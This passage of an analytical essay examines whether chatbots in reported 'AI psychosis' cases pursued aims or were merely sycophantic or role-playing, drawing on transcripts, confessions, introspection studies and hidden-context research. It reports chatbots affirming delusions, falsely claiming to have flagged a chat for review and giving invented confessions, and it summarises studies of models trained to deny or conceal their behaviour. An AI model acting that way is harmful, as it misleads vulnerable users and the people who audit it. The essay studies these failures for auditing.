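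An experiment could rule these explanations out, but nobody can ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages their delusions. Researchers can still experiment on the chatbot's side of the conversation. 404 Media describes a study that tested several chatbots at the first message of one delusional conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. At the first message, GPT-4o wrote that it had no emotions or consciousness. With the full history in its context, it wrote, "I am becoming". GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst overall, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

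Here the history clearly caused the change, because the researchers varied it. The better results of the two newer models show that a long delusional history doesn't make every chatbot continue the delusion. However, the history contained both sides of the conversation. To separate the effect of the chatbot's earlier replies from the effect of the user's messages, researchers would have to keep the messages and replace the replies with ones that don't support the delusion.

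### The Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about it. The conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days. With his permission, Hill and Freedman (2025) analysed the transcript for *The New York Times* and sent parts of it to OpenAI and to experts in AI and human behaviour. Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him that his discovery was real.

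The 50 failed reality checks are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem. Each check was a question rather than an objection, and a sycophantic chatbot would give the answer that Brooks plainly hoped for. The 50 answers were also not independent, since each one entered the context of the next. And if ChatGPT gave much the same reassurance every time, it showed no sign of changing its means, which the second criterion requires.

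The reporters also tried something close to a replay, giving parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and having each continue from there. Both replied much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. Yet according to Fortune (2025), a chatbot from the same Gemini family had helped Brooks break free of the delusion when he asked it about his discovery in a separate conversation.

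This test is some of the best public evidence about why ChatGPT behaved as it did. Models from two other companies continued the conversation in the same direction, which would be unexpected if ChatGPT had been pursuing an aim specific to its own weights. This suggests that the text of the conversation explains much of ChatGPT's behavior. The test can't exclude an aim, because three models with similar training might share a tendency, and the decisive moment may have come before the passages the reporters used.

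Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gave a similar explanation. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports her saying that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory and correcting course. OpenAI's spokeswoman told Hill and Freedman that the company was focused on "getting scenarios like role play right". Neither statement is evidence about what happened in this conversation, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the role-play explanation.

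Steven Adler, who led safety-related research and products at OpenAI until late 2024 (*About Chatbot Psychosis*, Santa Clara University), read the transcript separately. He ran automatic classifiers on a sample of 200 messages, using a set released by OpenAI and MIT. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. These rates describe one man's log and depend on automatic labels, so they share the weaknesses of the larger study. They also can't show whether ChatGPT was doing anything besides agreeing.

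Adler found that ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks it was flagging their conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing this. Winsome Marketing's *ChatGPT's Million-Word Descent* also recounts ChatGPT's claims.

The claim was false, and Brooks could not have discovered that from the chat. It resembles the lies about bookings that Williams and colleagues saw in their trained model, which told users what would earn their approval. But the lie is better evidence about the chatbot's reliability than about its aims, because several explanations fit it. A sycophantic chatbot would promise an upset user the report he wanted. A chatbot continuing the story of a conscientious assistant would say it had filed a report, because such an assistant would file one. A chatbot trying to keep Brooks's trust would have reason to calm him with the same promise.

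### The five criteria with the whole text in hand

Logs like these can partly test the first criterion, that the same end recurs across unrelated conversations. In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. This is a recurring behaviour but not yet evidence of a recurring end, and the researchers included these users because their logs showed delusions. A better test would take conversations that began with a recipe or a tax question and count how often the chatbot raised its own sentience unprompted. One participant supplied 984 conversations, which is probably enough to try this. If the chatbot did raise the subject, an auditor would still have to rule out memory carried over from earlier conversations, and the analysis left out the hidden messages that might show it. Mehta and colleagues' model can't help either, because it resets all influence to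 zero at the start of each conversation.

A full log should be most useful for the second criterion, since it contains every objection and every answer. Yet none of the ten user codes marks an objection, and Mehta and colleagues' model counts an objection as zero, the same as a thank-you or an unrelated question. Researchers could add a code for resistance to the existing logs with modest effort, and an auditor would learn more from it than from another count of flattery.

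Even then, some cases would remain unclear. One participant showed the chatbot articles and accounts from friends that contradicted its claims to sentience. According to Moore and colleagues, the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress." This could be a change of means, from argument to fear. It could also be flattery, since it implies that the participant is important. Or the chatbot could have been following the usual plot of a conspiracy story, in which the villains nearly always come after the person who finds out.

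The third criterion is that the behaviour depends on whether it serves the end. Testing this requires knowing what the chatbot would have written if one fact had been different, but a log contains only what it did write. Even with 4,761 conversations, this can't be reliably inferred by comparing users who objected with users who didn't, or users who mentioned a close friend with users who said they were alone. For example, users choose when to object, and may do so when the chatbot has become unusually strange, so the replies after objections could differ from other replies for reasons unrelated to the objection.

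Complete logs provide little evidence about the fourth criterion, concealment. GPT-4o doesn't write hidden reasoning before it answers, so for most of these conversations even OpenAI has no private text to compare with the visible replies.

The logs are more useful for the fifth criterion, the source of the end, but mainly when that source is the user. Several participants clearly supplied the story themselves. One asked the chatbot to play a prophet and help write mystical texts, then came to identify it with a being from those texts. Another grew attached to a character in a screenplay and had the chatbot play it. In such cases, an auditor can trace the chatbot's behaviour to the user and doesn't need to look for another source. Other logs suggest that the chatbot introduced the idea. One participant's belief that they could see into the future began with the chatbot's mistaken explanation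 of physics, and another's chatbot asked the user to address it as an artificial general intelligence. These ideas may have come from the model, but a system prompt, a memory or an earlier conversation could also have supplied them, and the visible text can't rule that out.

### Why the same text can fit three explanations

Sycophancy, role-play and the pursuit of an aim differ in what the chatbot would do under other conditions. If all three would produce the same reply to the messages a user actually sent, that reply has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the others. If this is true of every reply, the ratio for the whole log is also 1, and an auditor can learn no more about which explanation is right from a million words than from a single excerpt.

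In practice, the two explanations will rarely make every reply equally probable, and small differences add up. Suppose each reply were just 1% more probable if the chatbot had an aim than if it were only sycophantic. Over 1,000 replies, the combined ratio would be 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000 to 1 in favor of an aim. On this arithmetic, a long log could settle whether the chatbot had an aim even if no single message was striking.

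The probabilities are hard to estimate that accurately because nobody has a precise description of what a purely sycophantic GPT-4o would have written to Brooks. Errors also add up across replies as quickly as evidence does. If an auditor estimated the ratio at 1.01 per reply when it was really 0.99, an error of about 2%, they would become almost certain of the wrong answer, because with the true ratio the log would favour sycophancy by about 23,000 to 1.

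Longer logs can't remove this error, because it affects every reply. The auditor needs new observations for which the explanations make clearly different predictions, such as replies to a firm objection that the user never made. To get them, someone has to run the model again with the original context.

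## What a chatbot says about its own motives

Running a model again takes records and equipment that families don't have. Some users and relatives have instead asked the chatbot why it behaved as it did. Some of its answers are among the most quoted lines from these cases because ChatGPT seems to admit to manipulating someone.

A person's confession to manipulation is strong evidence because people usually have something to lose by confessing and usually know more about their own motives than others do. A chatbot loses nothing by confessing, and researchers disagree about whether its statements about itself draw on any information that a reader of the log doesn't have.

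### The confession to Eugene Torres

ChatGPT told Torres, the Manhattan accountant, that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them. It also suggested that he abandon his friends and family and change his medication. *‘I Manipulated. I Lied’* (Abdullahi, 2025) summarises a *New York Times* report that when Torres confronted ChatGPT, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." ChatGPT also claimed to have done this to 12 other people, none of whom had "fully survived the loop", and to be undergoing a "moral reformation".

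Torres prompted the confession, but the summaries don't quote his exact words. Abdullahi writes that Torres "confronted" the chatbot, and Ha (2025) writes in *Spiraling with ChatGPT* that he had become suspicious. The wording matters because "admit that you manipulated me" asks for a confession and leaves less room for a denial than "did you lie to me?"

Some of the confession is true, since ChatGPT had told Torres many false things. But the model could call them lies without knowing its own motives, because they were in the conversation. The claim about 12 other people was probably invented, like its false claim to Allan Brooks that it had flagged their chat for review. ChatGPT can't look into other users' conversations, and even if OpenAI had trained it on some of them, it could hardly have known who "survived". OpenAI could search its logs for 12 similar users, but it has so many users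 that it would probably find them whether or not the claim was true. The "moral reformation" can't have been literally true, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

The confession may be better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved than of what its motives were. After Torres stopped believing its flattery, ChatGPT switched to remorse, and he stayed involved. According to Abdullahi, he came to believe that he was responsible for protecting ChatGPT's "morality". The switch could be a change of means after resistance, as the second criterion requires. However, Ha reports that ChatGPT also encouraged him to contact the *Times*, which would be odd if it aimed to keep him to itself. The exchange also reads like a thriller scene in which the villain repents and gives the hero a new mission. An auditor would have to replay the conversation from Torres's challenge to see whether ChatGPT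 usually responded this way, and whether it did so outside the story.

### The self-report on Jacob Irwin

Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker from Wisconsin, came to believe with ChatGPT's encouragement that he had worked out how to travel faster than light. He went to hospital twice in May 2025 with manic episodes. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) reports that his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, read his chat log and then typed "please self-report what went wrong", without mentioning his condition. Good Morning America, citing Irwin's lawsuit, says she asked for a "self-assessment of what went wrong". In either wording, she assumed that something had gone wrong but didn't accuse ChatGPT of having a motive, and the parts of its answer that the *Journal* quotes don't include an admission of one.

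The *Journal* reviewed all of Irwin's chats from 1 May onwards, so readers can compare the self-report with its quotations from the log.

| What ChatGPT reported | What the log and other records show |
|---|---|
| It had failed to interrupt what might have been "a manic or dissociative episode" | The hospital diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Irwin had told ChatGPT that his mother thought he was acting crazy |
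| It had not given him enough reality checks | When he asked if he was unwell, it answered, "No. Not by any clinical standard" |
| It had matched his "tone and intensity" | When he called it a "hype man", it told him that he had built "god-tier tech" |
| It had blurred role-play and reality | The log reads like an elaborate role-play, but Irwin took it literally |

ChatGPT's self-report mentioned mania, which Gajdosik had not raised, but the signs of it were already in the context if she asked in the same conversation or if the product inserted memory from it. The self-report is also milder and less accurate than the chat log. It describes things that ChatGPT failed to do, whereas the log shows ChatGPT telling a man in a manic episode that he was well.

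The two confessions also describe the same product very differently, though they were made within a few months of each other. When Torres accused ChatGPT of lying, it described itself as a schemer that had broken 12 people. Gajdosik asked for a report on what went wrong, and ChatGPT wrote something like a hospital's review of an accident. The two users may have had different versions of the model, but the simplest explanation is that each answer matched the way the question was asked.

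### Why all three explanations predict a confession

A sycophantic chatbot confesses to deception because a suspicious user wants to hear that he is right. Role-play can also produce a confession. Kashmir Hill told The Jordan Harbinger Show that people in these spirals don't realise they have slipped into "a role playing mode". In a story about a deceptive machine, a confession is an obvious next scene. A chatbot trying to influence the user might confess too, because a denial could end the conversation, while an apology might win back his trust.

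In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot accused of having an aim confesses 90 times in 100 if it is only sycophantic and 70 times in 100 if it has the aim, because the other 30 times it denies the aim to protect it. The likelihood ratio for a confession is 70/90, or about 0.78. An auditor who gave the aim a 10% chance before reading the confession should lower that estimate to about 8%.

Models also explain their mistakes fluently without understanding them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six recent models on guessing an author's age, then gave them the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in only four of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. The model that most fluently described the bias behind its errors was also the most affected by it.

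An auditor can measure how often a chatbot confesses to things it didn't do. For example, the auditor could replay the Torres conversation and falsely accuse ChatGPT of having told Torres to sell his house. If ChatGPT confesses to a fraction *f* of such false accusations, then its confession to a similar accusation multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by at most 1/*f*. If *f* is 50%, the confession at most doubles the odds, but if *f* is 2%, it could multiply them by up to 50.

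### What would make a confession informative

A chatbot's confession about its motives is stronger evidence if nobody asked for it. It would have to come in an ordinary conversation, perhaps about a tax form, with no accusation, story or earlier discussion of the chatbot's nature. Sycophancy and role-play are unlikely to produce such a confession, but with hundreds of millions of users, even very rare ones will sometimes occur, and people will share them.

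A chatbot's account of its own motives should also contain facts that someone can check and that were not in its context. "I manipulated you" contains no such facts. But if a chatbot reported that it discourages people from confiding in their siblings but not in their parents, an auditor could look for that pattern in other users' logs, which the chatbot had never received. The claim would have to be specific enough that a guess would probably be wrong.

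Finally, the same confession should recur in fresh sessions with the same snapshot and no memory. The auditor should also vary the question, asking in some sessions why the chatbot was so honest with the user. If the chatbot admits to manipulation when accused of it and claims honesty when praised for it, it is agreeing with whatever the question assumes. A recurring confession isn't enough without the checkable facts, because models learn from the internet, where stories of machines confessing to secret plans are common. Later models may also have learned from reports about Torres.

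### Can models report on their internal states?

Even a confession that passed these tests would be surprising unless models can observe something about their own workings. The best-known evidence that they can is in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and his experiments first appeared in 2025. To find a pattern that represented a concept such as dust, he gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

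To succeed, Claude had to report an injected thought before it mentioned the word, and then identify the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, did so about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injected thought, Anthropic's released models never reported one. The question had to be fairly specific. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which is closer to Gajdosik's question, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

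Another of Lindsey's experiments is more directly about motives. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't belong, and in the next turn Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account of its intention therefore depended on its internal activity as well as the text. But Lindsey had written the word, so a model can be wrong about its intentions even when its report draws on its internal state.

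Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may only be detecting that something is odd. They could not test Lindsey's models, so they repeated the injection experiment on openly available ones. In added trials, they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected real injections fairly well, but often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. They conclude only that detecting injections doesn't prove that models can introspect. A chatbot might similarly report that something is wrong with it just because its conversation has been bizarre for weeks.

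*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives two further reasons for caution. In one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers suppressed the part of its activity linked to refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Training a model to refuse, and to deny having thoughts, may therefore hide some of what it can detect, so a denial is also weak evidence. The model also invented reports when the researchers had it write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, and Torres's chatbot confessed during that kind of story.

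These experiments all concern a single word or pattern injected moments earlier. An aim that lasted for months would be a tendency of the model, and *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their tendencies. The study measured 12 model setups on nine sets of tasks, asked each to predict its own behaviour, and correlated the predictions with the results. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

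When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation alone, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, and to 0.28 when they answered those questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. So the models' answers seem to contain a little information about how AI systems behave and almost nothing extra about the model itself. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, although it sometimes did. Models also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. An unprompted confession would go against that tendency, which is another reason to take it more seriously than one that a user demanded.

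Other studies have found that language models have some self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had access to information that wasn't in the records. But it had been trained specifically for this task, and ChatGPT is not known to have had such training when it answered Torres and Gajdosik.

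### Hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning, where it exists, is better evidence than a confession. The model writes it before the reply rather than weeks later, and doesn't address it to the user, so it is less likely to flatter the user. The reasoning is also part of the context for the reply, so it can affect what the model writes. An auditor can test this by deleting a sentence from the reasoning and sampling the reply again.

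Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) show in *Did you lie?* how much a model's reasoning and its reply can differ. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in ways that they would deny when asked. One version assumed that every user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, then told the user that it had no information. A user's transcript would contain only the denial. If an auditor found a similar gap between a chatbot's reasoning about a user's brother and its reply about him, the gap would count towards the fourth criterion, concealment.

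A second model that read the reasoning could tell lies from honest answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that didn't use the reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65. If that model caught 82% of lies and wrongly flagged 18% of honest answers, a flag would raise the probability that an answer was a lie from 10% to about 34% (a likelihood ratio of about 4.6), which is useful but far from proof. Cooney and colleagues also warn that the score is partly an artefact of having selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

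In other models, the reasoning may leave out what drove the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints to the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. So a chatbot could be aiming to keep the user dependent even if its reasoning never mentions that aim.

Sampling a chatbot's reasoning repeatedly can help reveal an aim if the chatbot omits it at random. If a chatbot mentioned its aim in 30% of its reasoning texts, the chance that 20 independent samples would all omit it is about 1 in 1,250. But if training had taught the model never to write the aim down, 20 samples would be no more informative than one. Cooney and colleagues also note that even an honest model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

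Reasoning that does state an aim isn't conclusive either. The model reasons with the whole conversation in its context, so after a month of playing a jealous companion it may plan its next reply in character. An auditor would have to check whether the same plan appeared without the role-play.

Many of the best-known conversations were with GPT-4o, which does not write out its reasoning. Newer models often do, but Cooney and colleagues caution that reasoning that isn't transparent is not enough to establish what a model believes. Before relying on such reasoning, an auditor would have to test how often it reveals an aim that researchers have deliberately planted in the model.

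## What the model was given that the transcript does not show

When ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that his discovery was real, the model had received OpenAI's instructions before his messages, and the product may have added notes from his earlier chats. His transcript includes none of this text. Hidden text can make a chatbot return to a subject that the user never raised, and an unannounced change of model can suddenly alter its behaviour. Either can look like the pursuit of a goal to someone who sees only the transcript.

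### How a product builds the context

A model keeps nothing between replies, so the product has to build the context again each time the user sends a message. Products differ in the details, but a typical one combines these texts in roughly this order:

1. The system prompt, with the developer's instructions on tone, safety and the available tools.
2. Custom instructions, which the user typed into the settings, perhaps months earlier. They might give the chatbot a name or ask it to be blunt.
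3. Saved memories, which are short notes about the user. The model wrote most of them during earlier chats.
4. Passages or summaries from past chats, which software selects because they seem relevant.
5. The current conversation, with any uploaded files and the results of tools such as web search. The user sees the chatbot's answer but often not everything the tool returned.
6. The user's newest message.

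A transcript usually contains only the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, and the chatbot adds that he deserves a good meal after the way his brother treated him. The chatbot appears to have brought up the brother unprompted, but the model may have been given a saved note about a quarrel just before the question about pasta.

Even the system prompt can vary between users. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reprints, in Chinese translation, a prompt for the chatbot Grok 3 that its developer, xAI, published that May. The prompt includes a line about searching the web only if search is on, and a passage about earlier conversations only if memory is on. If two people with different settings asked Grok the same question on the same day, the model would therefore receive different instructions.

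A transcript can also contain earlier messages that the model no longer received. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o's context limit as 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 94,000 words at the paper's conversion rate. Brooks's transcript is more than ten times as long, so by the end the model could receive less than a tenth of it at once. An objection from his first week may have dropped out of the context by his third. If ChatGPT then repeated the claim he had objected to, a reader would see persistence, but the model would have had no record of the objection.

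### Memory and the appearance of a lasting aim

In 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, which are notes that users can read and delete in the settings. On 10 April 2025, it added a second feature that draws on all of a user's past chats. Paying subscribers got it first, and other users got a lighter version in June. Users can switch this feature off, but they cannot see a list of what it inserts.

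Adam Raine died the day after OpenAI announced the second feature, so it can explain almost nothing that ChatGPT wrote to him. Any continuity between his chats must have come from saved memories, old conversations he reopened, or things he repeated. Jacob Irwin's chats in May and Stein-Erik Soelberg's last months of use came later, when either feature could have carried a delusion from one chat into the next. An auditor would need their settings and the text the features inserted to know whether this happened.

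Memory is a serious problem for the first criterion, that the same end recurs across unrelated conversations. If a chatbot mentions a user's divine mission in 30 of his 50 new chats, but memory had added the note "user believes he has a divine mission" to all 50 contexts, a chatbot with no aim might mention it just as often. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so the mentions would be little evidence of an aim. The number of chats doesn't help, because 50 chats that share one note are closer to one observation than to 50.

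Some users carry a character from chat to chat themselves, like the participant mentioned earlier who kept pasting in a ritual text. Pasted text appears in a full log, but a saved memory doesn't. If the user has deleted the memory, only the developer may be able to recover it.

Finding the note doesn't settle where the goal came from, since the model usually wrote the note. The model may have recorded a mission the user had announced or one it had first suggested itself, so the auditor has to look for the source in the earlier conversation.

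In the experiment described earlier, Nicholls and colleagues used a 116-turn delusional conversation to show how text can carry a character from one model to another. A researcher wrote the user's side, playing a depressed and withdrawn man called Lee, and GPT-5 Instant replied through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. By the end, GPT-5 had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and begun a shared log of evidence that reality was a simulation. The researchers then gave this conversation to five models, labelled so that each would treat Anima's replies as its own.

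GPT-4o took over the chatbot's role from another model. Human raters scored its replies for risk from 0 to 3, and the average rose from 0.77 when it was given no conversation history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. In one test, when the user revealed that the conversation was an experiment and asked the model to assess its own conduct, GPT-4o defended replies that the other model had written.

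Only text passed between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but someone who met Anima first in GPT-5 and then in GPT-4o might think that a single being with a single project had survived the change of model. By contrast, the two models that did best, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, responded more safely with the full history than without it.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a later study, criticizes the experiment for covering only five models, using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies, and not making the AI itself an object of the delusion. The last objection is hard to reconcile with Anima. A bigger problem for the chatbot cases is that Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, not the versions people were using in 2025. They also gave the models no system prompt or memory.

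ChatGPT's memory features insert far less text than 116 turns of conversation, but even a small amount may be enough to change a model's replies. When a user with no history declared his love to Grok 4.1 Fast, it denied having feelings. The researchers then informally tried adding details, such as calling the model Anima and mentioning shared discoveries, and these often transformed its replies. A name and a shared discovery would fit easily into a saved memory.

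### Grok's "white genocide" replies

Hidden instructions can produce what looks like a political agenda. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Newsday (2025), the questions concerned baseball, video games and a streaming service's new name. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok wrote about attacks on white farmers.

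By the first criterion alone, Grok's behavior is better evidence of an aim than anything in the published ChatGPT cases. Grok kept returning to one subject with different users who had said nothing to prompt it, and it repeated a view that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had often expressed.

xAI gave its explanation the next day. It said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". If so, the end came from the developer's instructions, and Grok fails the fifth criterion. The timing fits, because a new prompt takes effect immediately and the replies appeared to have stopped by the following day. Golbeck had already suspected something of the kind. A chatbot's wording normally varies, she said, but Grok kept making nearly identical points.

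The only support for the explanation is still xAI's own statement. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the company did not say who had made the change. xAI had also blamed an employee in February, after someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether this came from the same change. Readers couldn't tell from the replies alone whether it did.

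*Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok told users its creators had given it instructions, before the company offered its own explanation. This differs from ChatGPT's confession to Eugene Torres because a model can repeat an instruction from its prompt, while a motive that training put into the weights isn't available as text. But Grok can also read posts on X, where people were already speculating about the cause, so it may have been repeating their guesses.

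After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders check for such instructions, though not reliably. In July, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, the company blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line was missing from the published prompt history, which he criticised xAI for updating by hand. An auditor who trusted that history would have looked for the cause of the remarks in the model's weights.

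### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A training update can change a chatbot's behaviour just as suddenly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in late April 2025, and many users complained that its flattery made it unusable. The company withdrew the update within about a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI later said that it had combined several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

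This resembles the experiment by Williams and colleagues, who trained a model to earn approval and found that it learned to treat susceptible users differently. OpenAI described a model that flattered users in general, which is sycophancy. If the updated model flattered some people more because they rewarded it more, that would be a step towards goal-directed influence. An auditor would need logs from many users during that week to check this.

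From outside, the GPT-4o update looked much like the Grok incident, because in both cases a chatbot's behaviour changed abruptly for many users and changed back when the company intervened. But Grok was given an instruction in its context, while the update trained flattery into GPT-4o's weights, so any goal the update instilled would count as the model's own. An auditor can't tell the two cases apart from the replies alone and would need the prompt and the model snapshot.

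It is easy to overestimate how much the update explains about the published cases. Adam Raine died before OpenAI released it, and Brooks began his conversation after OpenAI had withdrawn it. However, OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version that may also have been sycophantic. Nicholls and colleagues write that reports of delusions involving GPT-4o were rare until about a year after its release, when several updates had made it more flattering. They add that cases may have become more common, or may only have received more attention.

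In a conversation that continued through that week, the user would have talked to two versions of the model. ChatGPT's replies would have suddenly become adoring and, a few days later, noticeably cooler. A reader who didn't know the version had changed might think ChatGPT was courting the user and then withdrawing its affection to make him try harder.

### Test groups, switching and chance

Companies often test a new version of a model on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. Two people who opened ChatGPT on the same morning and saw the same model name may therefore have talked to different versions.

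The model can also change within a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI had announced by October 2025 that it might move users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or to a model that reasons before answering. If a user mentioned suicide, the next reply might be careful and refer them to a helpline, and the one after that might be as affectionate as before. A reader could think the chatbot had briefly pretended to be responsible, when the careful reply had come from a different model. The model label in the user's export would show the switch only if it recorded the model that replied rather than the one the user chose.

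Random sampling also makes replies to the same prompt vary. Nicholls and colleagues generated only one reply for most of their prompts, but repeated two of them five times. With one, Claude Opus 4.5 took the same position every time. With the other, in which the user hinted at suicide in metaphors, Grok 4.1 Fast affirmed the idea in four replies and hedged in one. The model's stance was fairly stable in both tests, but two prompts can't show how much chance matters in general.

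### The same model through the website and the API

Most researchers test models through an API, which lets their software send text to a model without going through the chatbot's website. This is cheaper and easier to control, but the chatbot product may add instructions, filters or model switching that the API leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues tested how much these differences matter.

The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was easily drawn into strange ideas. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic experiences, AI consciousness and similar subjects. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each answered all 14, once through the API and once on ChatGPT's website. OpenAI described the API versions in its documentation as the models then used in ChatGPT.

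Two research assistants marked each instance of eight behaviours in the replies and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn. Harmful behaviour covers sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice. Protective behaviour covers pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referrals to help.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour | Delusion reinforcement | Referrals to help |
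|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 6.59 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 | 3.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 | 1.06 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. Its score for referrals to help was 40 times as high on the website, but that ratio is very uncertain because the API score was close to zero and the website score varied widely between conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the website score runs from about 0.1 to 1.5. The switching between models that OpenAI had announced might also explain part of the difference, since GPT-5 may have written some of the referrals in conversations labelled GPT-4o.

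GPT-5, by contrast, gave fewer protective replies on the website than through the API, so the website did not make every model more cautious.

The gap between GPT-4o's two routes also shrank during the conversations. For delusion reinforcement and escalation, it had closed by about the fifteenth turn. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early in a website conversation, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn seven. This may be because cautionary instructions in a system prompt lose influence as a delusional conversation fills more of the context. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the model stopped being cautious once it had won the user's trust.

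In August 2025, a test of GPT-5 through an API endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests, found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues sent the same opening messages to that endpoint in October, they found roughly the reverse, although OpenAI had kept the endpoint's name. GPT-4o had barely changed. An auditor who ran replays in October to explain a conversation from August could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who ran them in August.

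These conversations were few and short, the user was simulated, and the two assistants agreed only moderately. The researchers also used temporary chats, so memory could not affect the results. The study therefore shows that the product and the API can differ greatly, but not what memory adds.

### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations instead of simulating them. They took 589 stretches of conversation, most just under 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 of the users described earlier who had reported psychological harm. At each user message, they gave a model the recorded conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They scored that reply but left it out of the conversation, so the model always continued from the original text.

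Newer models were not consistently better than older ones, and no model avoided the harmful behaviours entirely. The GPT-4o result matters most here because GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. When the researchers ran it again, it showed these behaviours much less often than the original replies did. In the delusional category, which includes endorsing delusions and claiming sentience, the rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. It fell from 62.2% to 35.5% for sycophancy and from 67.0% to 36.0% for expressions of closeness.

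Part of this drop arises because the researchers selected stretches of conversation where a behaviour was especially common, so the original rates were bound to be high. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random, and a researcher keeps only ten-reply stretches in which it did so at least eight times. About one stretch in 18 would qualify, and the average rate in those would be 82%. If the same model then wrote new replies with exactly the same context, the rate would fall back to 50%. A drop almost as large as the one in *DelusionEval* can therefore occur without any hidden input.

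The earlier study of these logs makes it possible to check whether the choice of stretches had this effect.

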